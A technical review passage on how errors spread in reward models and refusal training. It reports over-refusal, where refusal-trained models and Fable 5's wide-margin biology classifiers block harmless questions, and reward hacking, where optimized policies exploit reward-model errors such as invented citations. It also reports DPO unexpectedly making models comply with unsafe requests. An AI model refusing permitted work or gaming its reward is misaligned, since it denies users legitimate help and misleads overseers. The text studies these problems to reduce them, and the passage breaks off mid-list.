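Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested this by altering RewardBench, a standard test in which the better of two responses should get the higher score. They used 28 kinds of change that should not affect which response is better, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. The ten reward models they tested were among the best on the original benchmark, but all of them lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the one that did best on the original benchmark was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28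 kinds of change.

In the benchmark's maths problems, the correct response always put its final answer in a box, while the wrong response put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, although the mathematics was the same. The model had used format as a shortcut. As with length, the shortcut worked because format separated right from wrong responses as well as the mathematics did.

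Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own, with these results:

| Type of prompt | Accuracy on original wording | Accuracy after all changes | Points lost to paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

Paraphrasing hurt the reward model most on safety prompts. The training data contained no examples specifically about safety, so the model had to judge these prompts from what it had learned about ordinary conversations. Penalizing the model for scoring paraphrases differently made it more robust overall.

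A similar problem occurs in robotics when a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, provides the reward. The model takes a recording of the robot and a description of the goal, and scores the robot's progress from 1 to 5. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept each recording fixed and changed only the wording of the description. They used 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases. Some paraphrases replaced words with synonyms, some changed the sentence structure, and others switched between describing the action and describing the desired result.

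Scores of 1 and 2 counted as failure and scores of 4 and 5 as success. The table shows how often the same recording received both verdicts under different paraphrases.

| Model | Synonyms | Sentence structure | Action or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 19.3% |
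| Qwen3-VL 235B | 20.3% | 22.8% | 25.7% |
| RoboReward 4B | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |

Changes in meaning probably explain little of this, because three language models had screened the paraphrases. In a sample of 210, they caught 24 of the 25 that human checkers considered different in meaning. The larger Qwen model contradicted itself more often than the smaller one. Newer general-purpose models have since been released and may do better.

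The two RoboReward models, which were trained on robot recordings with progress scores, were the most consistent overall. They had an advantage because their developers also created the benchmark from which Jeung and colleagues took their recordings. When Jeung and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several recordings, the more consistent models picked better ones, even among models with similar average error.

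In reward models too, how close two responses are inside the network can differ from how close they are in meaning. If a developer lowers the score of one long, harmful answer, the correction may also lower the scores of long, harmless answers, yet leave a reworded copy of the harmful answer with much of its old score. Both teams compared the scores of finished models and did not track individual updates, so it remains unknown how much of a correction carries over from one wording to another.

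### How optimization finds overrated responses

An overrated response does little harm if the language model almost never produces it. Optimization makes such responses common because it favors high scores even when they are wrong.

The simplest kind of optimization is best-of-N sampling, which generates $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose 99% of responses get accurate scores, which follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% have a true quality of -1, but the reward model gives them all a score of 6 because they contain invented citations.

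| Responses generated | Chance that at least one has invented citations | Average score of the chosen response | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.06 | -0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.97 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.72 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 6.00 | -1.00 |

Picking the highest-scoring of 10 responses improves quality because all 10 scores are usually accurate. But when there are 1,000 responses, the highest-scoring one almost always contains invented citations. The learned score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization.

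Errors do not always have this effect. If they were random, normally distributed and as variable as true quality, half of any gain in score would be real, however many responses the system generated. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. The damage depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimization favours. True quality can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Spillover makes the harmful kind of error more likely, because rewarding the wrong feature raises the score of every response that has it.

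Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_0$. If the optimization is perfect, the resulting policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the reward model overrates one of them by 10. If that response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference model, the average error is only 0.001. With $\beta=1$, however, the formula multiplies its weight by about 22,000, and it then makes up 69% of the policy's output.

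*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically in a simplified setting, where the true reward depends on one hidden feature of a random input with many dimensions. A small network must first find the feature, then learn how reward depends on it. Training gives high-reward examples exponentially more weight, just as the policy does. If the weighting is too strong at the start, a few misleading examples can dominate before the network has found the right feature. With moderate weighting, a constant fraction of the neurons find it, and stronger weighting is then safer. When the weights come from an imperfect reward model, its errors grow, which leaves less room to optimize safely. Real preference data are much messier than the random numbers and scores used in this analysis.

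### Measuring overoptimization

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so researchers often use a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judgement. The gold model labels the training data for a smaller proxy model. Researchers then optimize against the proxy and check the results with the gold model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They measured optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the reference model, which is zero when the two match and grows as their output probabilities move apart. For best-of-N sampling, the conventional estimate is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or about 3.6 for 100 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then fell. Larger proxies and more training data reduced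 the problem, but the effect of data did not follow a clear formula.

Aouad and colleagues studied the same question with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling reached before any decline. This peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0%. Under both formulas, the benefit of more data shrinks quickly. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%.

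They also derived the formula mathematically by assuming that the qualities of different responses are unrelated. Under this assumption, a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, as if the scores were stored in a lookup table. In the experiment, all the test prompts were new, so the proxies could judge the responses only by generalizing from other examples. The close fit therefore supports the formula as a description of the results but provides little evidence about how errors spread.

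The same pattern appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports an experiment on medical questions in which the score used for training climbed to 72%, while the true score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had fallen by step 600. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set may not predict how well it withstands optimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. These models consistently beat verdict-only models on validation tests, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers trained policies against them.

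### Accuracy inside and outside the training distribution

Optimization can also lead a policy to write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured reward model accuracy on such responses. They relabelled 30,000 preference pairs with a gold model and used the pairs to train proxy reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They then trained Alpaca-7B, a language model, against the proxies.

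To decide which responses were familiar, they trained each proxy to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its own training data. A response was "supported" if the training data made every token in it possible at its position, and "unsupported" otherwise. They then paired each response with one that the original Alpaca model gave to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one.

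The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its ordinary test set. With unsupported responses, agreement fell to 58.10%, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses became more common during training, and in the methods that overoptimized, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as overoptimization began. Penalizing those tokens kept their number low and prevented overoptimization. Using several reward models together did not, perhaps because they all overrated the same unfamiliar responses.

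Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Unsupported responses were most common late in training, after training had already selected for high proxy scores, and this selection alone makes overrated responses more common. Comparing supported and unsupported responses from the same stage of training, with similar proxy scores, would help separate the two effects. Dai, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gold model is more consistent than human raters, so the figures could differ with real people.

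## Safety classifiers and refusal training: spread to harmless look-alikes

A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests has to separate them from harmless ones, even if it never outputs a harm score. Developers usually teach this by fine-tuning the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals. The probability that the fine-tuned model begins its answer with a refusal is then a learned estimate of harm. Errors in this estimate can spread between similar prompts, as they do in a safety classifier.

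"How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine question about stopping a computer program, but it shares a verb and a sentence pattern with questions about killing people. If the tangent kernel links the two strongly, a training step that makes the model more likely to refuse one can also make it more likely to refuse the other. Even when every training label is correct, this can cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

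### Refusals that rise together

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracks this spread during training. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. Refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless look-alikes rose together as training went on. By the end, the two larger models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, and all three models refused between 21% and 34% of the 250 hand-written look-alikes in XSTest.

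The researchers tracked a few individual prompts more closely by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of stock refusals. This total refusal probability rose and fell together for a question about eliminating jobs at a company and a question about "terminating people I don't like". In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, even a request to describe how hurricanes form reached a refusal probability of about 10% for part of the training, but the probability for that request barely changed in the larger models.

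They then estimated the kernel between 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. A language model's kernel has an entry for every pair of possible next tokens, so they reduced it to one number:

$$\frac{\|K(x',x)\|_F}{\|K(x',x')\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Between harmful prompts and look-alikes, this number was high at the start and stayed high throughout. Refusal training had not taught the models to treat the two groups differently. It had acted on a similarity that was already there.

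The measure has two weaknesses. It is never negative, so it shows how strongly an update on one prompt affects another but not whether refusals become more or less likely. It also divides by the kernel of only one of the two prompts, so prompts with large gradients can look similar to everything. That may explain the odd result that look-alikes scored as more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts did to one another.

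A high kernel value and a rising refusal rate don't prove that the harmful examples caused the false refusals, since any fine-tuning might have caused them. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) controlled for this in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They took two Llama models that already had safety training and fine-tuned them on elaborately framed harmful prompts, paired with the models' own safe responses. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy of each model on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. The look-alikes in the table are harmless requests with the same elaborate framing.

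| Measure | Model | Before | After harmless prompts only | After harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes refused | 8B | 22.4% | 32.4% | 83.8% |
| Look-alikes refused | 3B | 14.3% | 17.6% | 90.0% |
| Plain harmless prompts refused | 8B | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% |
| Plain harmless prompts refused | 3B | 5.1% | 4.1% | 55.1% |
| Harmful prompts given a harmful answer | 8B | 11.5% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
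| Harmful prompts given a harmful answer | 3B | 20.1% | 11.8% | 1.1% |

Fine-tuning by itself had a small effect, so the harmful examples caused most of the increase in refusals. Refusals of plain harmless prompts also rose, but by less. Training seems to have made the models more likely to refuse in general, with the largest increase on prompts most similar to the training examples.

### Separating the groups before refusal training

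If the kernel between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes is the problem, one remedy is to reduce it before teaching any refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a stage of contrastive training before ordinary refusal training. This stage makes the model's internal activations more similar for prompts in the same group and less similar for prompts in different groups. The researchers used 250 look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts. They applied the contrastive training at a middle layer, froze the later layers, and gave the most weight to pairs furthest from their target similarity.

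The table compares refusal training alone (first figure) with the two-stage method (second figure). The first five rows are separate tests of harmless look-alikes.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest answered | 73% → 98% | 66% → 93% | 79% → 93% |
| CoCoNot answered | 88% → 98% | 87% → 96% | 94% → 99% |
| OR-Bench answered | 72% → 83% | 34% → 71% | 59% → 85% |
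| OKTest answered | 75% → 86% | 87% → 94% | 89% → 92% |
| PHTest answered | 75% → 86% | 80% → 91% | 85% → 90% |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts | 72% → 81% | 95% → 94% | 93% → 91% |

The XSTest figures overstate how well the method works, because the contrastive stage trained on those same prompts, but the other four tests used new prompts. The OR-Bench result for the smallest model is uncertain because the researchers report both 83% and 93% for the same settings. Simply adding the XSTest look-alikes, with helpful answers, to the refusal training data helped less, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score on OR-Bench from 34% to 53%.

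The extra stage took under a minute, compared with about 20 minutes for refusal training. The main drawback was lower answer quality. For both larger models, GPT-4o-mini preferred the two-stage version's answers to those of the version with refusal training alone only about 46% of the time. Llama-3-8B's score on a science knowledge test also fell from 45% to 39%. Training the smallest model for five passes instead of three cut its win rate from 51.8% to 44.3%, probably because the activations had moved too far from what the later layers could use.

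The measured kernel between harmful prompts and look-alikes fell substantially after the contrastive stage, which is good evidence that the method works as intended. The accompanying proof that pushing two activations apart must reduce the kernel between them is weaker. One step replaces the product of the activations' lengths with their inner product and treats the result as an upper limit, but an inner product can never exceed the product of the lengths. For example, if two activations of length 1 are at right angles, the product of their lengths is 1 and their inner product is 0. Separating activations may therefore reduce the kernel in practice, but the proof does not guarantee it.

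A later comparison was less favourable. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used the method to train three other models and tested each on five sets of look-alikes. It beat plain fine-tuning in only 7 of the 15 comparisons. Their plain fine-tuning already included look-alikes with helpful answers, and their models had already been through safety training. The contrastive stage may help most before a model has learned to refuse.

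### What makes two prompts similar

The kernel measures similarity but does not show what causes it. Wording may be one cause. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that a harmful training prompt usually contains harmless parts, such as "Can you help me" or "create a video", and that training links these to refusal as well. They call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

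In the test, GPT-4o rewrote each harmful training prompt to remove the harmful intent and keep everything else. For example, a prompt about stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. GPT-4o then reworded each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time. The tested model was a Llama-3 model with its original safety training removed, and the table shows how often it refused these prompts. The last column shows the results when harmless examples had 80% of the weight in training.

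| Harmless version | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the original | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| First rewording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Second rewording | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Third rewording | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Refusals fell with distance from the training prompt, as spillover predicts. But the rewordings also became vaguer, and vague requests may seem safer in themselves. Even before the new training, a Llama 2 model refused 22.2% of the closest versions and only 3.2% of the most distant ones.

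A second explanation is that models represent look-alikes and harmful prompts in much the same way, whatever the wording. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of three models. The probes learned to separate 100 malicious prompts from 100 plainly harmless ones with high accuracy, but they classified 100 look-alikes much like the malicious prompts.

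The models may still be able to tell harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes. The probes were trained only on clear cases, which a probe could separate just by detecting alarming topics. Such a probe would misclassify every look-alike on an alarming topic, even if the activations also contained information about intent. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, an unsupervised clustering method separated harmful prompts from look-alikes with less than 76% accuracy at every layer, but clustering picks up the largest differences between prompts, and the difference in intent may be small.

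Chen and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes formed visibly separate groups at layer 13 of 32, then overlapped increasingly in later layers. The model seems to compute something that distinguishes them and then make less use of it. However, the evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can hide separation in other dimensions.

Their analysis of gradients is more informative, because it includes the direction of the effect. Let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal to a look-alike minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. A small training step on harmful prompts, with average gradient $\bar g$ and step size $\eta$, changes it by

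$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big(g_{\text{refuse}}-g_{\text{help}}\big)\cdot\bar g$$

where $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the loss gradients for training the model to refuse the look-alike or to answer it. If $\bar g$ is more closely aligned with $g_{\text{refuse}}$, the step makes a refusal relatively more likely. Chen and colleagues measured greater similarity to $g_{\text{refuse}}$ in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

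They also found that gradients from different harmful prompts were very similar, partly because refusals are so repetitive. Two hundred gradients of equal size add up to 200 times one gradient if they point in the same direction, but only about 14 times (the square root of 200) if their directions are unrelated. Gradients from harmless prompts varied much more, so training the model to help with those prompts is less likely to build up an equally strong effect in the opposite direction.

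Their remedy, GOAL, finds the ten main directions of the harmful gradients and removes them from the updates on look-alikes. It also adds a contrastive term. Models trained with GOAL answered the largest share of look-alikes, or tied for it, in 13 of 15 comparisons, with safety scores at least as good as those from plain fine-tuning. Used alone, the gradient correction beat the contrastive term in 14 of 15. The correction stops training on helpful answers from moving the parameters in the harmful directions, but it doesn't change the updates on harmful prompts, which can still spread refusals to look-alikes.

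These accounts are compatible, because shared wording can produce overlapping activations, which can produce similar gradients. Only the gradient account predicts whether a given update will raise or lower the refusal rate. Neither shared wording nor overlapping topics explains every case. In one of Xue and colleagues' experiments, the Llama-3 model refused 95.8% of a set of primary-school maths problems after refusal training, though those problems have almost nothing in common with harmful requests. A general shift toward refusal explains that result better.

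### Examples on both sides of the boundary

The model that refused maths problems had also trained on about 22,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. When Xue and colleagues replaced these instructions with 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful training prompts, the model refused only 1% of the maths problems. Refusals on a difficult set of look-alikes fell from 99.9% to 59.2%.

Training on harmless examples that closely resemble harmful prompts helps surprisingly often with maths problems too. A likely reason is that ordinary instructions differ from harmful prompts in many ways, such as topic, length and phrasing, and a network can fit the training data using any of them. It might then mistake a maths problem for a harmful prompt because of whichever difference it used. The network can no longer fit the data using these differences when the harmless examples share nearly everything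 with the harmful ones except intent.

The matched examples did not remove the problem. Xue and colleagues write that refusals fell below the untrained model's level, but their figures show refusals at or above that level on all five tests for both models they trained this way. The Llama-3 model also answered harmful prompts more often, with the rate on one test rising from 1.4% to 8.0%.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar tradeoff. When they alternated each harmful prompt with a harmless one in the same elaborate style, the 8B model's refusals of look-alikes fell from 83.8% to 49.0%, and its harmful answers rose from 2.1% to 5.1%. The model still refused look-alikes more than twice as often as it had before any fine-tuning.

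In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same elections. Training on refusals alone made the model refuse far too often. In one version, refusals of the targeted requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, but refusals on XSTest, which is not a test of political prompts, also rose from 2% to 74%.

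They then built pairs of prompts that shared a topic and differed in what the user wanted. One prompt in each pair called for a refusal and the other for an answer. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless halves to a separate training run changed the results on 1,539 new pairs:

| Prompts in the new pairs | Without the harmless halves | With the harmless halves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
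| Harmful prompts refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the model made about seven fewer false refusals for every extra harmful request it failed to refuse. That trade-off might be acceptable for political persuasion, but probably not for instructions that could kill many people. The results come from one topic and mostly one model. The benefit of pairing is also uncertain, because an equal number of harmless political prompts without harmful partners might have worked too.

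The source of the answers mattered too. López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside dataset with answers Qwen3-8B had written to nearly the same prompts. A second model had checked the new answers. Refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. Training a model on text unlike its own may therefore cause some false refusals, although the checking could also have reduced them.

### When training on refusals makes them rarer

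Spillover can also cause missed dangers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct but reduced them. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses.

For each unsafe prompt, Llama wrote two responses. A judge model labelled each as a refusal or not, and the researchers marked refusals as the preferred responses. Llama already refused most of these prompts, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Although no part of the training rewarded helpfulness, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% after DPO, and that of a smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

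DPO can succeed at its objective even when the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. In their experiments, much of the lost probability went to answers that complied with unsafe requests.

#### Where the probability goes

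The effect appears even with one prompt and one-word answers. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B to answer "Sure" rather than "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

A language model scores each possible next word by taking the inner product of a vector for that word with a hidden vector for the text so far. DPO moves the hidden vector toward the preferred word's vector and away from the rejected word's. Suppose the word vectors are

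- "No": $(-1,\,0)$
- "Never": $(-1.5,\,1)$
- "Yes": $(1,\,0)$

and training prefers "No" to "Never". The hidden vector then moves in the direction $(-1,0)-(-1.5,1)=(0.5,-1)$. A step of size 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 1.75 and the score of "No" by 0.5, so the gap widens as intended. But the score of "Yes" rises by 0.5. Because "No" and "Never" are both negative, subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share, and what remains can point toward the opposite meaning. Training also adjusts the word vectors themselves, which pushes "No" up, so the result depends on which effect is stronger.

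#### A score for risky pairs

For longer responses, the tangent kernel gives a simple condition. Write $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. A small DPO step changes the log-probability of $y^+$ in proportion to

$$K(y^+,y^+)-K(y^+,y^-)$$

The preferred response becomes less likely if the push down from the rejected response outweighs its own push up. Computing the full kernel is expensive, so Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper score, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

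$$\text{CHES}=h^+\!\cdot h^- - \|h^+\|^2$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over all the tokens in each response. Apart from its sign, this is the kernel condition with inner products of summed hidden vectors in place of the kernel. If $h^+=(2,0)$ and $h^-=(3,1)$, the score is $6-4=2$, a warning that the preferred response may become less likely. If $h^-=(0,3)$, the score is $-4$.

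To test the score, the researchers sorted a general preference dataset by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the scores in a group, the more the preferred responses lost probability. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden vectors predicted this loss. The raw score is often high when the rejected response is longer, because a longer response adds more vectors to the sum. The researchers therefore corrected for length before using the score as a filter.

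Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest corrected scores prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Adding ordinary training on the preferred responses also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. So did replacing the models' own responses with human-labelled ones from a varied set of models, which avoided the displacement altogether.

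Ren and Sutherland described a related cause of the same failure, the squeezing effect, which arises when the rejected response is already very unlikely. In this experiment the model had written both responses itself, so probably neither was especially unlikely, and the similarity between them is a better explanation. The filter's success supports this explanation, but filtering may force a developer who wants to improve an already cautious model to discard most of the pairs the model generates.

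### The biology classifiers on Claude Fable 5

False refusals can also be deliberate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the model's biology classifiers to block almost every biology question. When one of these classifiers fires, a less capable model answers instead.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company released Fable 5 with a classifier that raised many false alarms. Tests had indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and harmful biology requests can look like ordinary research. A more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The false alarms sent users to a weaker model for everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork.

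Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same approach for computer security. The company deliberately has its classifiers block requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail and consulting experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In testing, biology questions triggered about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design because they have both beneficial and harmful uses.

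Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next model, applies the 85% figure to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower category than all biology-related switches. Either way, the figure measures false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate.

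The miss rate matters because there are two ways to reduce false alarms. Suppose a classifier's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones.

| Classifier | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks scores above 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Blocks scores above 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Retrained so that harmful prompts average 3, blocks scores above 1 | 16% | 2.3% |

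Either moving the threshold or separating the groups better can cut false alarms from 50% to 16%, but only better separation does so without missing more dangers. Anthropic attributes its improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from dual-use ones. It says it used new rules and new training data, which fits that explanation. Comparing miss rates from before and after the change would confirm it.

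#### Deliberate width or spillover

A false alarm is spillover only if it goes against what the developers trained the system to do. In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers wanted the models to answer harmless prompts and never labelled the look-alikes as prompts to refuse. The models refused them anyway, which is clear evidence of unintended spread. But at Fable 5's launch, the system was usually working as designed when it blocked a question about a blood test, so the high rate of false alarms is weak evidence of spillover.

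The two are connected, though, because a developer who could separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly would not need a margin. The margin's width partly reflects how much error the developer expects near the boundary.

Anthropic's computer-security classifier is a more likely case of spillover in a deployed system. In late June, the company trained a new version to block one specific behaviour, and reported that this version also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had not set out to block debugging, but accepted the extra false alarms as a tradeoff. However, a lower threshold for flagging requests could have had the same effect, and the company did not publish measurements that would distinguish this from spillover.

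The security classifiers used with Fable 5.1 interrupted users of Anthropic's coding tool about 60% less often per session than the earlier classifiers. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets the model search for software vulnerabilities. Blocking those requests used to count as correct, so allowing them reduces interruptions even if the classifiers are no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

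## When spread helps: judging inputs that were never tested

The spillover that makes a chatbot refuse a harmless question about Python processes also lets it refuse harmful requests that its training data never contained. Developers want the second effect because they mostly use safety signals on new inputs. Whether an update helps or harms at a neighbouring input depends on the signal's existing error there.

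### A test for a helpful update

Let $e$ be the signal's error at the neighbour (its output minus the correct value), and let $d$ be the amount by which the update moves the output there. The squared error changes by

$$(e+d)^2-e^2=d\,(2e+d)$$

The error $e$ shrinks only if the change $d$ has the opposite sign and is less than twice the size of $e$. A change of $-e$ removes the error, and a change beyond $-2e$ leaves a larger error in the other direction.

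Suppose a robot works near a cliff. The correct cost is 1 within 1 m of the edge and 0 everywhere else, but the cost model outputs 0.2 everywhere. The model then trains on a correct label of 1 at 0.8 m from the edge until it fits. This update raises the output by 0.4 at both 0.5 m and 1.1 m, which are equally far from the training point.

| Position | Correct cost | Output before | Output after | Squared error before | Squared error after |
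|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m from the edge | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1.1 m from the edge | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The same correct label helps on one side of the danger boundary and harms on the other.

The tangent kernel gives a more general version of the test. Let $\rho=K(x',x)/K(x,x)$, and suppose it is positive and stays fixed while the update removes the whole error $e_x$ at the training point. The neighbour's output then moves by $-\rho\,e_x$, so its squared error falls if

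$$\frac{e_{x'}}{e_x}>\frac{\rho}{2}$$

In the cliff example $\rho$ is 0.5, so for spread to help, the neighbour's error must have the same sign as the error at the training point and be more than a quarter as large. The ratio of the neighbour's error to the training point's error is 1 at 0.5 m and -0.25 at 1.1 m. For a very small step, only the sign matters.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

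Squared error penalizes a missed danger and a false alarm of the same size equally. Suppose instead that a fall is a loss of 100, a needless detour is a loss of 1, and the robot avoids any position with an output above 0.5. The update in the table blocks both positions. It prevents a loss of 100 each time the robot would have visited the dangerous position and adds a loss of 1 each time it would have visited the safe one. The update therefore lowers the total loss if the robot would visit the safe position less than 100 times as often as the dangerous one.

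Now suppose the outputs are 0.6 at both positions, and training on a safe label at 1.1 m lowers both below 0.5. The robot saves 1 on each visit to the safe position and loses 100 on each visit to the dangerous one. So near a cliff, it makes sense to let danger labels spread further than safety labels. The fear radius does this by treating the states just before an accident as dangerous too.

For a chatbot, where harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, a 100-to-1 difference in harm might not justify the same policy.

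### How SafeOpt approves settings nobody has tried

Safe Bayesian optimization deliberately relies on spread. It aims to tune a machine or a treatment in as few trials as possible without ever trying an unsafe setting, so each trial must provide information about untested settings. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method. One of the paper's examples is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a bad pattern can be painful and doctors would start from patterns similar to those they know to be safe.

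Each setting $x$ has an unknown score $f(x)$, and a setting is safe if its score is at least $h$. High scores are good here, unlike high costs.

SafeOpt models the score with a Gaussian process, which gives every setting an estimate $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The user chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, separate from any network's tangent kernel, that states how closely the scores at two settings should agree. After some measurements, listed in $y$, the model gives

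$$\mu(x)=k_x^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_x$$

where $k_x$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the tested settings, $K$ holds the kernel values among the tested settings, and $\lambda$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The lower bound on the score is $\ell(x)=\mu(x)-\beta\sigma(x)$ and the upper bound is $u(x)=\mu(x)+\beta\sigma(x)$, with $\beta$ setting the width.

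The user supplies at least one setting known to be safe. SafeOpt then repeats four steps:

1. Compute both bounds for every setting, keeping the tightest found so far.
2. Add a setting $x'$ to the safe set if some $x$ already in the set satisfies $\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$. Here $d$ is distance and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the score can change per unit of distance.
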